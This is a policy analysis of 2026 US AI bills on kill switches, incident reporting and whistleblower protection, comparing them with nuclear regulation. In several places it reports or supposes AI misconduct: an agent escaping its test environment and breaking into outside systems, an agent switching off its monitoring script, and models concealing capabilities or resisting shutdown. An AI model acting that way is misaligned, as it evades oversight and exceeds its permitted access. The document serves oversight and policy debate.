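Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. The bill would have the Secretary of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), require companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models. It covers AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

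A company would also have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its capabilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage.

After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to cut off users, slow the system down or shut it off. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating data. Officials would check that it had complied, inspecting its premises if necessary. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day, and other violations, including a failure to report, up to $2 million a day.

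Homeland Security could subpoena documents or testimony. An employee who was afraid to volunteer information might talk under subpoena, but the bill would not protect her job afterward. The subpoena power would also be of little use until officials knew whom to ask. The emergency power depends on a finding that an incident "has occurred", so an employee's warning about a future danger would not be enough for a shutdown order, though evidence that the company had hidden an earlier incident could be.

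The bill excludes events during red-teaming "or other structured testing". The main AI accident of July 2026 shows why this could be a serious gap. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped the closed environment in which the company was evaluating it and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in was part of a test and therefore exempt. Officials could have replied that the definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agent had left. The text is unclear on this point, and the company would be the first to interpret it. Staff who disagreed with the company's interpretation would have no protected way to tell the department.

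### Two drafts with a duty of care

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in March 2026. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft runs to nearly 300 pages, puts a "duty of care" on AI developers, and combines AI and internet proposals from senators in both parties. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) called it the most comprehensive federal AI bill yet proposed.

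A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Whether a developer has met it depends largely on what the company knew about the danger and what it did in response, and employees can testify to both. But their evidence may come out only in a lawsuit after the harm, and a duty toward users does not by itself stop a company from punishing its staff. A draft of this size could address retaliation in a separate part, but neither that nor how the draft would enforce the duty of care is confirmed.

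In September, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on another Senate bill, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Reuters got these details from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks.

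The negotiators had not published any text by September 14 and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests. The reported terms do not mention whistleblowers, but without a text, this omission does not indicate whether the proposal would cover them.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcer | Insider clause |
|---|---|---|---|
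| S. 2938 | Take part in Energy Department testing; supply code, data and weights on request | Secretary of Energy runs the program; the bill names nobody to collect the fine | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Follow a published safety framework; undergo audits; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Commerce Department; US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general for penalties | None, but a "member of the public" may report an incident confidentially |
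| Secure AI Development Act | Give the NSA access 21 days before release; register the model | US Attorney General, after a notice from NIST | None in the testing and registry provisions |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a model down; report incidents within 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | None |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft) | Duty of care for AI developers | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
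| Senate negotiators' draft | Reported duty of care against catastrophic risks | No text published by September 14 | No text published by September 14 |

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Hawley introduced it. The FRONTIER Act had three sponsors from each party, but LegiScan's record from early September shows no action after the bill went to its committees in July. Warner's bill had no cosponsors in August, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), and King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Lieu was more hopeful about his own bill, and said in an August interview that his office published as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that hacks by AI agents made it urgent.

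Some smaller bills deal only with reporting. Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary NIST program to collect information on AI failures and vulnerabilities.

### A company's duty and a worker's right

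The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act require companies to report incidents and fine those that fail to do so. This duty is separate from protection for workers who know about an incident, which comes from an anti-retaliation clause that gives them a right they can choose whether to use.

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is in force, and the engineer who found that an agent had switched off its monitoring script tells her manager on Monday morning. If the event was a critical safety incident, the company arguably now has enough facts to start the 72-hour clock and must report by Thursday morning, though the act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. But the manager decides, perhaps sincerely, that the agent was following a badly written instruction. Deception by a model counts under the act only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company makes that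 judgment before anyone in government sees the log.

The company files no report, and the Under Secretary has no reason to ask for one. If the engineer uses the public channel and an investigation confirms her claim, the company could owe up to $1 million for every day it failed to report. If it fires her in the meantime, the act adds no penalty for the dismissal and gives her no way to get her job back.

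The size of the fines may even make her position worse. The fines give the company a strong reason to report before the deadline. But if it misses the deadline, the potential fine grows every day, reaching about $30 million after a month, and managers have more and more reason to keep staff quiet. The Kill Switch Act reduces this problem a little because, when setting a fine, the Secretary must consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, so a company that reports late may pay less.

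A company's duty to report would still be necessary if employees had a right to report. Even with legal protection, an engineer may stay silent because she fears for her reputation or trusts her manager's explanation. She may also see only one log, while the company can compare hundreds of runs. Mandatory reporting does not depend on one person's willingness to come forward, and it gives the regulator the same kind of information from every developer.

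The duty to report incidents also helps workers indirectly, as licensing rules would, because an employee who reveals an incident her employer failed to report is reporting a violation of law. She would still need a whistleblower law that covers her employer and the office that receives her report.

A worker's right to report concerns can also cover problems that no incident report would contain. For example, an employee can see long before anything goes wrong that nobody reads the monitoring logs.

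Congress can put incident reporting and whistleblower protections in the same bill. In July, the House voted 216 to 212 to pass a defense bill that would create a Pentagon-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with whistleblower protections. The program is for the Defense Department and would not give AI company staff a general reporting channel.

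## What a worker may report and what the worker can recover

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer text that did protect whistleblowers, the June 2026 discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Section 111 of the draft sets out what frontier developers must do and publish, section 112 covers audits, and section 113 forbids retaliation. The draft is the fullest known attempt to combine oversight of AI developers with whistleblower protection. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains only whistleblower provisions, but would protect reports on more subjects.

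### Section 113

According to the summary from Trahan's office, section 113 would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees or independent contractors for "lawfully reporting a violation of federal AI law". It would entitle a worker who suffered retaliation to her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, compensatory damages, litigation costs and attorney's fees.

Contractors matter because those who test a model for dangerous answers may see as much as employees do. The summary does not mention former employees or list the people or agencies to whom a worker may report. Accounts of the draft differ on which employers the section covers. The summary refers to "AI companies" in general, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists the section among the rules for developers of frontier models.

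The scope of the phrase "federal AI law" is unclear. It must include sections 111 and 112, but the draft would also raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI and make employers disclose when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff. It is unclear whether section 113 would protect an employee who revealed that her company had hidden AI's role in a layoff, since she would be reporting a violation of labor law.

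A bigger uncertainty is whether the summary's wording is shorthand for something broader. Grassley's bill defines "AI violation" to include a failure to deal with certain dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Section 113 has the same heading as the main section of his bill and offers the same main remedies, so Obernolte and Trahan probably borrowed from it. If they borrowed the definition too, section 113 would protect many more reports than the summary suggests.

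Other descriptions of the draft slightly favor the broader reading. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, an article for employers, warns that the draft would affect how they treat workers who raise "AI concerns". Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn leading state anti-retaliation laws into nationwide standards. Neither is strong evidence about a legal definition. As the summary words it, section 113 protects only reports of violations, so its value depends on what the rest of the draft forbids.

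### The duties a report could concern

The draft sorts developers by their revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. A company that has trained a frontier model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" if its revenue was over $50 million and a "large frontier developer" if it was over $500 million. A company with revenue of $50 million or less has no duties under section 111, however powerful its model.

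Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report on each new model, much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The same ban on knowingly false statements about catastrophic risk would apply, except to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

Frontier developers would also have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center. The draft and the FRONTIER Act both count unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents, but the draft also counts any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, this covers a user who tricks a model into ignoring one of its safeguards, which happens often, so employees would have a lot to report. If Congress added section 113 to the FRONTIER Act unchanged, the section would therefore protect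 fewer reports about failed safeguards than it would have in June.

Large frontier developers would have further duties. They would have to publish a safety framework explaining:

- which capabilities they consider potentially catastrophic, and how they test for them;
- how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
- how they protect the weights from theft;
- how they respond to critical safety incidents;
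- how they manage the risks of internal use, including a model getting around oversight.

The draft requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it, which would turn the company's promises into legal duties. Suppose a framework promises that outside experts will test every model before employees can use it, and the company skips the test to meet a deadline. An engineer could report the skipped test as a violation of section 111 without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

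But the company writes the framework, and one that promises to test "where appropriate" gives employees much less to report than one that promises specific tests on specific dates. With fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, a company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer the vague version. The FAQ from Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards, which might limit how vague a framework can be. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring regulations on a framework's minimum contents.

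Under section 112, a large developer would have to hire a federally licensed auditor (IVO), give it sufficient access to company materials, and let it check whether the company was following its framework. An employee who knew that managers had withheld a file from the IVO would have a violation to report.

The IVO would also judge whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An employee who thought the whole framework was inadequate would be in a weaker position. The summary describes a duty to hire an IVO to ensure that the framework is adequate, but does not make clear whether an inadequate framework is itself a violation.

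### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Congress Docket lists as S. 1792, has no revenue or computing threshold. It applies to anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker, and excludes only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. The table compares it with section 113.

| | Section 113, as summarized by Trahan's office | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
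|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees and independent contractors | The same, including former ones |
| Violations | Violations of "federal AI law" | Violations of any federal law, if related to AI |
| Dangers | Not mentioned | Failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security |
| Security lapses | Only if they violate federal AI law | Lapses that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI |
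| Recipients | Not listed | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with authority to act |
| Mistaken reports | Not mentioned | Protected if the worker's belief was reasonable |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, costs and fees | The same, plus any other appropriate remedy |
| Waivers | Not mentioned | No contract can waive the worker's rights or require arbitration first |

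The two texts differ on violations as well as dangers. If an AI company lies to investors about the safety of its model, it may violate securities law, which is not ordinarily considered an AI law. Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reported the lie, because the violation is related to AI, but Section 113, as worded in the summary, might not.

Grassley's bill has gaps too. It protects a worker who provides information or helps an official investigation, but it would not clearly protect one who refused to sign an altered test report and told nobody about the alteration. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has proposed protecting people who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break federal law or an AI-related state law, as well as colleagues who lawfully help with someone else's disclosure.

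AIWI also wants to protect everyone who has access to a system under a written agreement. Grassley's bill covers only people who work for pay, so it would leave out an academic who tests an unreleased model for free. The bill's list of recipients for protected reports omits journalists and private auditors. If the Great American AI Act draft were also in force, an engineer who volunteered information to an IVO might not be protected, since an IVO is neither a government agency nor part of her company.

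### Why protection depends on duties

A whistleblower clause tied to violations protects only reports about conduct the law forbids. If Congress enacted section 113 without sections 111 and 112, AI workers would gain little because few federal laws deal specifically with AI. The range of subjects workers can safely report grows with each duty added to the draft and shrinks with each exemption.

Members of Congress who negotiate over revenue thresholds or the definition of an incident are therefore also deciding whom the whistleblower clause protects. For example, if they doubled the threshold for large developers to spare midsized companies the cost of audits, employees of those companies could no longer rely on section 113 to report a broken safety framework, even though the text of section 113 would be unchanged.

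Grassley's bill depends less on other legislation. Its protections for reports of dangers and security lapses would work even if Congress never regulated frontier models. It also protects reports of violations of any federal law, so it would cover any new duty Congress passed. If the FRONTIER Act also became law, for example, Grassley's bill would cover a report of a hidden critical safety incident, even if neither law mentioned the other.

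### Three hypothetical reports

The following reports illustrate the difference. Each could come up under section 113, under Grassley's bill, or under S. 5616, which proposed pre-release review in 2024, if Congress had added section 113's wording to the 2024 bill.

#### An altered test result

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue finds that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A manager removes the finding from the transparency report, the company publishes the report, and an engineer tells the government.

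Section 113 would protect her, because section 111 forbids the company from knowingly giving a false impression of catastrophic risk in that report. Her protection would be less certain if she had objected a week earlier, before the company had published anything false, because a clause that protects reports of a "violation" may not cover a warning about a future one.

Grassley's bill would probably protect her at either point. Without a provision like section 111 in force, a misleading page on a company's website might not break federal law unless it deceived investors or customers. But hiding evidence that a model can help make a pathogen is hard to call an appropriate response to the danger.

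Altering the results of the evaluation S. 5616 prescribed would have violated that bill, so section 113's wording would have protected the engineer in that case too.

#### A danger that no rule names

Suppose utilities use a model to write control software for water-treatment plants. An engineer at the developer notices that the model keeps making the same error, which could let untreated water through. She tells her manager, who decides not to warn customers because a new version is due in six months.

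A coding error that could make thousands of people ill is not a catastrophic risk under the draft. Besides a large number of victims, the definition requires that the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If the company never built a safeguard for this problem, no safeguard has failed either.

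As the summary words it, section 113 would not protect the engineer if she went to the government, but it would if the section uses Grassley's definition of a violation. The uncertainty about the draft matters most in this case.

Grassley's bill would very likely protect her, because she can name the error and the kind of plant it affects, and her manager knew about the danger and chose to wait. Her first conversation with the manager is a harder case. The bill protects reports about a *failure to respond* to a danger, and at that point the company had not yet had a chance to respond. If the manager had fired her on the spot, she could have argued that firing her was the failure. Congress would be safer protecting reports of the danger itself.

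The evaluation in S. 5616 did not cover errors of this kind, so the developer could have ignored the problem without breaking any rule in the bill. The engineer therefore could not have relied on the wording of section 113.

#### A theft at a small developer

In the last case, a well-funded startup trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns only $30 million a year. Someone steals the model's weights through an account that the company forgot to close. The founders are raising money and tell nobody, so an engineer reports the theft to the government.

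The same theft at a company with $60 million in revenue would be a critical safety incident, which the company would have to report within 15 days. This startup is below the threshold, so it has no duty to report the theft, and the engineer has no violation of section 111 to report. The theft is a crime but probably not a violation of "federal AI law", so section 113 would not protect the engineer.

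This gap exists partly because revenue thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, and a startup with little income may find a reporting system expensive. But a company's weights can be worth stealing even if it has little revenue. The FRONTIER Act would require any company that has trained a frontier model to report incidents, whatever its revenue. A startup would therefore have to report the theft of its weights, but the Act would not protect an engineer who revealed that it had failed to do so.

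Grassley's bill would protect her for reporting the forgotten account even if nobody had used it yet, but only if the model is comparable to the state of the art at the time. If her company's model is a year behind the best ones, the company could argue that the model no longer qualifies. She might still be able to report the theft as a danger to national security.

Under S. 5616, the result would depend on the startup's security practices. The bill's cybersecurity standards would have applied to the startup because the threshold was computing power rather than revenue. Section 113 would have protected the engineer if she reasonably believed the company had broken those standards, assuming the clause covers mistaken reports. The forgotten account would be good evidence of a violation. In other thefts, a skilled attacker might have succeeded even though the company followed every standard.

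### What a worker who wins would recover

A worker first has to prove retaliation. Under Grassley's bill, she would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary has not made a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and have a jury decide.

The bill borrows its procedure and burden of proof from a law that protects aviation workers. Under that law, a worker has to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, but not that it was the only reason or the main one. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. This helps workers because most evidence about motive is in the company's files.

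The aviation law gives workers only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department. Grassley's bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit in most cases, but a worker can sue only after filing that complaint. Unless Congress clarifies the text, a worker who relies on the six-year limit could lose her case by missing the 90-day deadline.

Now suppose an engineer wins. Her salary was $240,000 a year, or $20,000 a month, and she gets her job back after 15 months. While she was out of work, she earned $90,000 as a consultant. Both texts offer double back pay, which would work like this:

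1. She lost 15 months of salary, or $300,000.
2. Back pay normally excludes what a worker earned elsewhere, so the company owes her $210,000.
3. Doubling brings this to $420,000.
4. At a simple rate of 7%, interest on the original $210,000 would add about $9,000, because each month's pay became due at a different time. If the court applied interest to the doubled amount, it would add about $18,000.

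Stock could matter more than salary. Suppose she would also have received $400,000 a year in company stock, or $500,000 over the 15 months. If a court treats the stock as back pay, she recovers twice its value, which brings her total before interest to $1.42 million. If it treats the stock as ordinary damages, she recovers its value only once, and the total is $920,000. Neither Grassley's bill nor the summary of section 113 mentions stock, so the courts would have to decide how to treat it.

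An engineer who found another job after a month would get much less, because her double back pay would be $40,000. If she won, she could still recover her legal fees, which may determine whether she can afford to bring the case.

Grassley's bill also forbids retaliation in the terms of "post-employment". This would help a former employee whose company canceled her vested shares because she talked to a regulator. Doubled back pay would not help her because she lost no salary, so she would need compensatory damages or an order to restore the shares.

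Grassley's bill would reinstate the engineer with her seniority, but it does not expressly give her back her old team or her access to unreleased models. A company could therefore reinstate her but keep her away from the work that led to her report. She could ask the court to order more under the "any other appropriate remedy" provision, or file a new complaint if the reassignment was retaliation.

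### Is "danger" too vague?

An employer could reasonably object to a law that protects reports of danger. Researchers disagree sharply about which AI systems are dangerous, and some employees of AI companies think the whole industry is taking reckless risks. Grassley's bill does not define "substantial and specific" or "appropriately respond", so a manager could struggle to tell an ordinary disagreement about a release date from a protected report. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could raise a safety concern first and then claim retaliation.

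The worker must usually have a reasonable belief, meaning that she actually believes what she reports and that someone with similar training and the same facts could reach the same conclusion. "Our models are becoming too powerful" would probably fail because it identifies no specific danger. A report that someone had switched off monitoring for a particular model, and that managers had refused to restore it, would have a much better chance.

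In federal employees' cases, courts applying the words "substantial and specific danger" have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. An employer could still dismiss a worker for poor performance if it could prove that this was the real reason. Because Grassley's bill limits who may receive reports, a vague standard would not let employees publish trade secrets.

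This reply works well for the water-plant error, where an engineer can show the faulty code. It is less convincing for the risks that worry many AI researchers most. Two competent researchers can look at the same test of a model's tendency to deceive its developers and disagree about whether that tendency will ever cause harm, let alone when. The reasonable belief standard protects an employee on either side of such a disagreement. But she could still stay quiet because she would not know in advance whether a judge would consider the danger specific enough.

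Reporting a violation takes judgment too. An employee would have to decide whether a company "knowingly" gave a false impression, or whether an odd output meant a safeguard had failed. But she could at least point to the text of a rule, which also gives the employer advance notice of what it must not do.

Congress could compromise by protecting reports of violations and of the catastrophic risks defined in the draft. Employers would know more clearly which reports are protected, and an employee would be protected if she reported a pathogen risk before her company had broken any rule. But the engineer who found the error in the water-plant software would again have no protection, because the draft's list of catastrophic risks does not include the kind of danger she found.

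## Who receives a report and what the regulator can do with it

The outcome of a worker's safety report depends on which office receives it and whether its staff can check the claim and make the company act on it. Nuclear power is the fullest American example, because the agency that licenses the plants also takes reports from their workers. The draft Great American AI Act would give an AI regulator some of the same functions, but no inspectors.

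### The path of a report

In the earlier example, an engineer found that an AI agent had switched off the script monitoring it, and her manager decided that the event did not count as an incident. She now writes to the regulator.

Someone at the receiving office has to open the message and recognize what it is. Even though OpenAI is a well-known company, word of its email about the Medicare breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. A message from a stranger about a monitoring script could take much longer.

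A regulator that receives a report has to keep the employer from finding out who sent it. Leaving out the whistleblower's name may not be enough. If the report describes a monitoring log that only four people could open, asking the company about that log narrows the search to those four. Officials can hide the source by asking for all the monitoring logs from the same month, but then they have far more to read.

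Next, officials have to work out what the log means. The agent may have followed a badly written instruction, or it may have been evading oversight. They will probably have questions for the engineer, but they cannot ask them if she wrote anonymously and left no way to reply. They may also lack an agreed test for telling which explanation is right. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this problem about a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, noting that its severe-risk evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist.

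To go further, the regulator needs the company's records. An informal request warns the company and can take weeks, during which the company may delete old logs in the ordinary course of business. A subpoena is stronger, though the company can fight it in court. An inspection lets officials see whether the script is still running and talk to the engineer's colleagues without a manager in the room. Much of what officials want to see at an AI company is inside computer systems, so without their own access they will see only what the company shows them.

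Even a regulator that has confirmed a reported problem needs a legal basis to act. The company may have broken no rule, or the only available penalty may be so drastic that officials hesitate to use it.

Finally, somebody should tell the engineer what happened to her report. She may be able to correct a misunderstanding, and if she hears nothing she may go to a newspaper, where she has less legal protection. Her colleagues will also notice whether reporting made any difference.

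### How nuclear regulation divides the work

A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the NRC stations inspectors at every operating plant. If a worker reports a danger and loses her job over it, the Labor Department decides whether she gets the job back. The NRC investigates the danger and can punish the company for retaliating.

The worker's claim comes from section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects employees of license holders and their contractors who report a possible violation of nuclear safety law, refuse to take part in one after pointing it out, or testify about it. She has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. The burden of proof is much like the one in Grassley's bill. The department can order reinstatement, back pay and damages. If it has not made a final decision within a year, she can sue in federal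 court.

Section 211 also bars the NRC from delaying action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. If the Labor Department rules against the worker, the NRC may not consider that ruling when it decides whether the hazard exists. A worker who correctly reports a cracked pipe can still lose her retaliation case because she filed it late.

The NRC has its own rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7. It cannot use the rule to give a worker her job back, but it can fine the company, or suspend, revoke or refuse a license. The rule also forbids agreements that would discourage an employee from talking to the NRC, including a settlement of her Labor Department case. The NRC is unlikely to respond to one dismissal by revoking the license of a reactor that supplies a large city. But a utility needs the agency's approval for decades, so even a modest penalty matters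 to it beyond the money.

Safety concerns go to the NRC's allegation program. The agency defines an allegation to include any unproven claim of "impropriety or inadequacy" in the activities it regulates, according to its *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*. A worker can therefore make an allegation without naming a rule the company broke.

A panel of NRC staff judges how serious each allegation is and chooses how to check it. The panel can send inspectors, refer suspected deliberate wrongdoing to the agency's investigators, or ask the plant's owner to look into the matter and report back. The last option saves inspectors' time, but it means the company investigates itself and may guess who complained. The NRC normally withholds the worker's name from the company, except when she alleges retaliation, because the company has to know whose dismissal it is defending. When the NRC finishes,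 it writes to her with the outcome.

### What the allegation numbers show

The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which is updated monthly, lists 269 allegations between January 2022 and January 2026 for the 26 sites from Arkansas Nuclear One to LaSalle, about half of the country's reactor sites. The NRC confirmed at least one concern in 42 of them, or about 16%, according to its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received*. The rest were not necessarily false, because the NRC was still checking some of them and a worker can accurately describe something that the plant's license allows.

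The rate differs greatly between plants. The table shows later NRC figures, covering January 2022 to June 2026, for all allegations and for those the agency both confirmed and acted on, for example by citing a violation.

| Plant | Allegations received | Confirmed, with regulatory action |
|---|---|---|
| River Bend, Louisiana | 20 | 11 |
| Saint Lucie, Florida | 35 | 9 |
| South Texas Project, Texas | 26 | 6 |
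| Sequoyah, Tennessee | 21 | 3 |
| Palo Verde, Arizona | 19 | 1 |
| Quad Cities, Illinois | 19 | 1 |

The NRC cautions that one action may relate to several allegations about the same matter, so River Bend's high count could reflect a few problems that many people reported.

Saint Lucie received 21 of its 35 allegations in 2024. According to the trends report, about 79% of that year's concerns about a "chilling effect", where workers are afraid to raise safety problems, came from plants in the NRC's southeastern region. Saint Lucie accounted for 30% of those, and the NRC confirmed that the plant's operations department had a chilled work environment. The agency thus treats fear among staff as a safety problem even before anyone has proved that the company fired a particular person for speaking up.

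Insiders may have the most to report before a nuclear plant starts up. At the two new Vogtle reactors in Georgia, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted 28 allegations from workers, contractors and anonymous sources in 2022, when crews were still finishing the reactors, and five in 2023. The number may have dropped because construction workers left, but the drop also fits the argument that an AI regulator would benefit most from insiders' reports before a model's release.

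Even this well-established program is sometimes slow to resolve allegations. The NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists 81 unresolved allegations at reactor sites as of June 2026. At least one, at the Clinton plant in Illinois, was received in 2024 or earlier, so it had been open for about a year and a half or more.

The best-known failure dates from the 1990s, when George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected that operators were moving the reactor's entire load of hot fuel into a cooling pool during refueling, although the plant's license documents assumed a smaller load. The NRC's inspector general later criticized agency staff who knew about the practice and didn't enforce the license. After the case became public, the NRC ordered the plant's owner to hire an outside monitor to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. Galatis had statutory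 protection, and the NRC had inspectors at the plant, but those inspectors had grown used to the practice he reported.

### Reporting channels in the Great American AI Act draft

The Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI 180 days from enactment to open a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents, much like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The sender would have to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and could amend the report later.

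CAISI would still not have to review a report from the public, and an employee still could not use the separate channel for catastrophic risks. Someone at CAISI would have to read the engineer's message to see who had sent it, but could then set it aside.

The draft's full text also resolves some of the uncertainty that the summary from Trahan's office left about section 113. A worker could report to the same recipients as under Grassley's bill, but she would need a reasonable belief that someone had violated a federal law related to AI. The definition omits the dangers that Grassley's bill covers. A cross-reference to the statute for federal employees might cover some of them, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, reads the section as protecting only reports of violations and calls that a serious defect.

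The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft's 15-day deadline for developers is longer than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow. CAISI could still use the deadline to check an insider's report against what the developer had reported. If the engineer's message described an event three weeks old and the company had reported nothing, CAISI would know that the company either disagreed with her or had missed the deadline.

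If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it. According to the summary from Trahan's office, this report also goes to CAISI, but the draft names "a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction", which could be a local police department. The draft also exempts these urgent cases from the 15-day rule, so a company could argue that it never has to tell CAISI about them. Congress presumably did not intend to keep reports of the worst incidents from its technical experts, and a one-line amendment would fix this.

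### What CAISI could do with a report

The draft's sections on CAISI, transparency and audits contain no power to issue subpoenas or inspect a company's premises. The closest substitute is CAISI's power to order a large developer to get an extra audit, either to verify compliance or after a critical safety incident. CAISI could then read the full audit report and its supporting files.

An extra audit could come fairly close to an inspection, because the licensed auditor (IVO) may ask for unredacted records and for access to systems and staff. But the company would still hire the IVO and would learn that CAISI had become suspicious. Developers with revenue between $50 million and $500 million would not have to be audited. Section 113, like Grassley's bill, also does not list auditors as recipients of reports, so an engineer fired for what she told the IVO would have to argue that she had been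 assisting a government investigation.

CAISI could not impose fines itself. It would refer violations to the US Attorney General, who could sue for the daily fines and ask a court to order the company to comply. Bullock writes that the draft clearly penalizes a developer that fails to hire an auditor or open its files, but is less clear about what happens when the auditor finds the developer's safeguards too weak. A company might be able to ignore the auditor's recommendations without penalty. He adds that Trahan's office has signaled it may be willing to fix both this gap and the whistleblower section.

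CAISI could not stop a release either, but the Commerce Department has found another way to do so. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to prohibit Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, this forced the company to withdraw public access entirely. He considers the legal authority potentially questionable and notes that the company got no due process. A report to Commerce could therefore lead to drastic action even without a new law, but an employee could not predict that action, and her employer would have no clear way to contest it. A final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would at least require written findings.

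### Auditors and state attorneys general

Under the draft, an IVO could bypass an inactive CAISI by referring violations of the audit rules directly to the US Attorney General and to every state attorney general who has opted in. It would have to do so within seven days if it decided a violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have seven days to tell CAISI about new information that invalidated an earlier favorable finding, and the developer would then have seven more days to respond.

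The IVO's referral power seems too narrow. It covers violations of section 112, which deals with audits, while the duty to follow a safety framework is in section 111. An IVO that found the company had skipped a promised test would have to report it to CAISI, which might not pass it on.

State attorneys general who opted in would receive incident and audit reports, and could sue for the same penalties as the federal government. Trahan's office says this means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". If CAISI ignored the engineer's report, a state attorney general with a copy could still act on it. But while the US Attorney General is suing a company, no state can bring a new case against it over the same violation, and any existing state case on that violation pauses, so a slow federal case could delay state enforcement.

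Sharing reports with the states also makes it harder to keep the engineer's identity secret. The opt-in, read literally, includes reports from the public, so a message she sent to CAISI in confidence could reach dozens of state offices. The draft has CAISI limit access to staff who need to know, and Commerce could write rules for sending reports securely to the states. Those rules should let CAISI remove a sender's name before sharing a report, or require CAISI to ask the sender first.

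### Whether CAISI suits the role

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Congress has not formally authorized it, as FedScoop notes. The draft would do so and authorize $100 million a year, compared with current funding of $15 million. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows.

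The best argument for sending reports to CAISI is its experience testing models. If an engineer claims that an agent disables its monitoring under certain conditions, CAISI's staff could try to reproduce the behavior, while an ordinary labor or consumer investigator would have to rely on what others said. Bullock also argues that government needs more than a few months to build technical capacity, so it makes sense to start now.

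CAISI would regulate companies whose voluntary cooperation it also needs. Under the draft, it would speed up AI adoption, help companies follow best practices, write voluntary standards, and run the audit system. According to DLA Piper, the draft takes text on CAISI from an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act. That may be why the new enforcement duties fit badly with CAISI's other duties.

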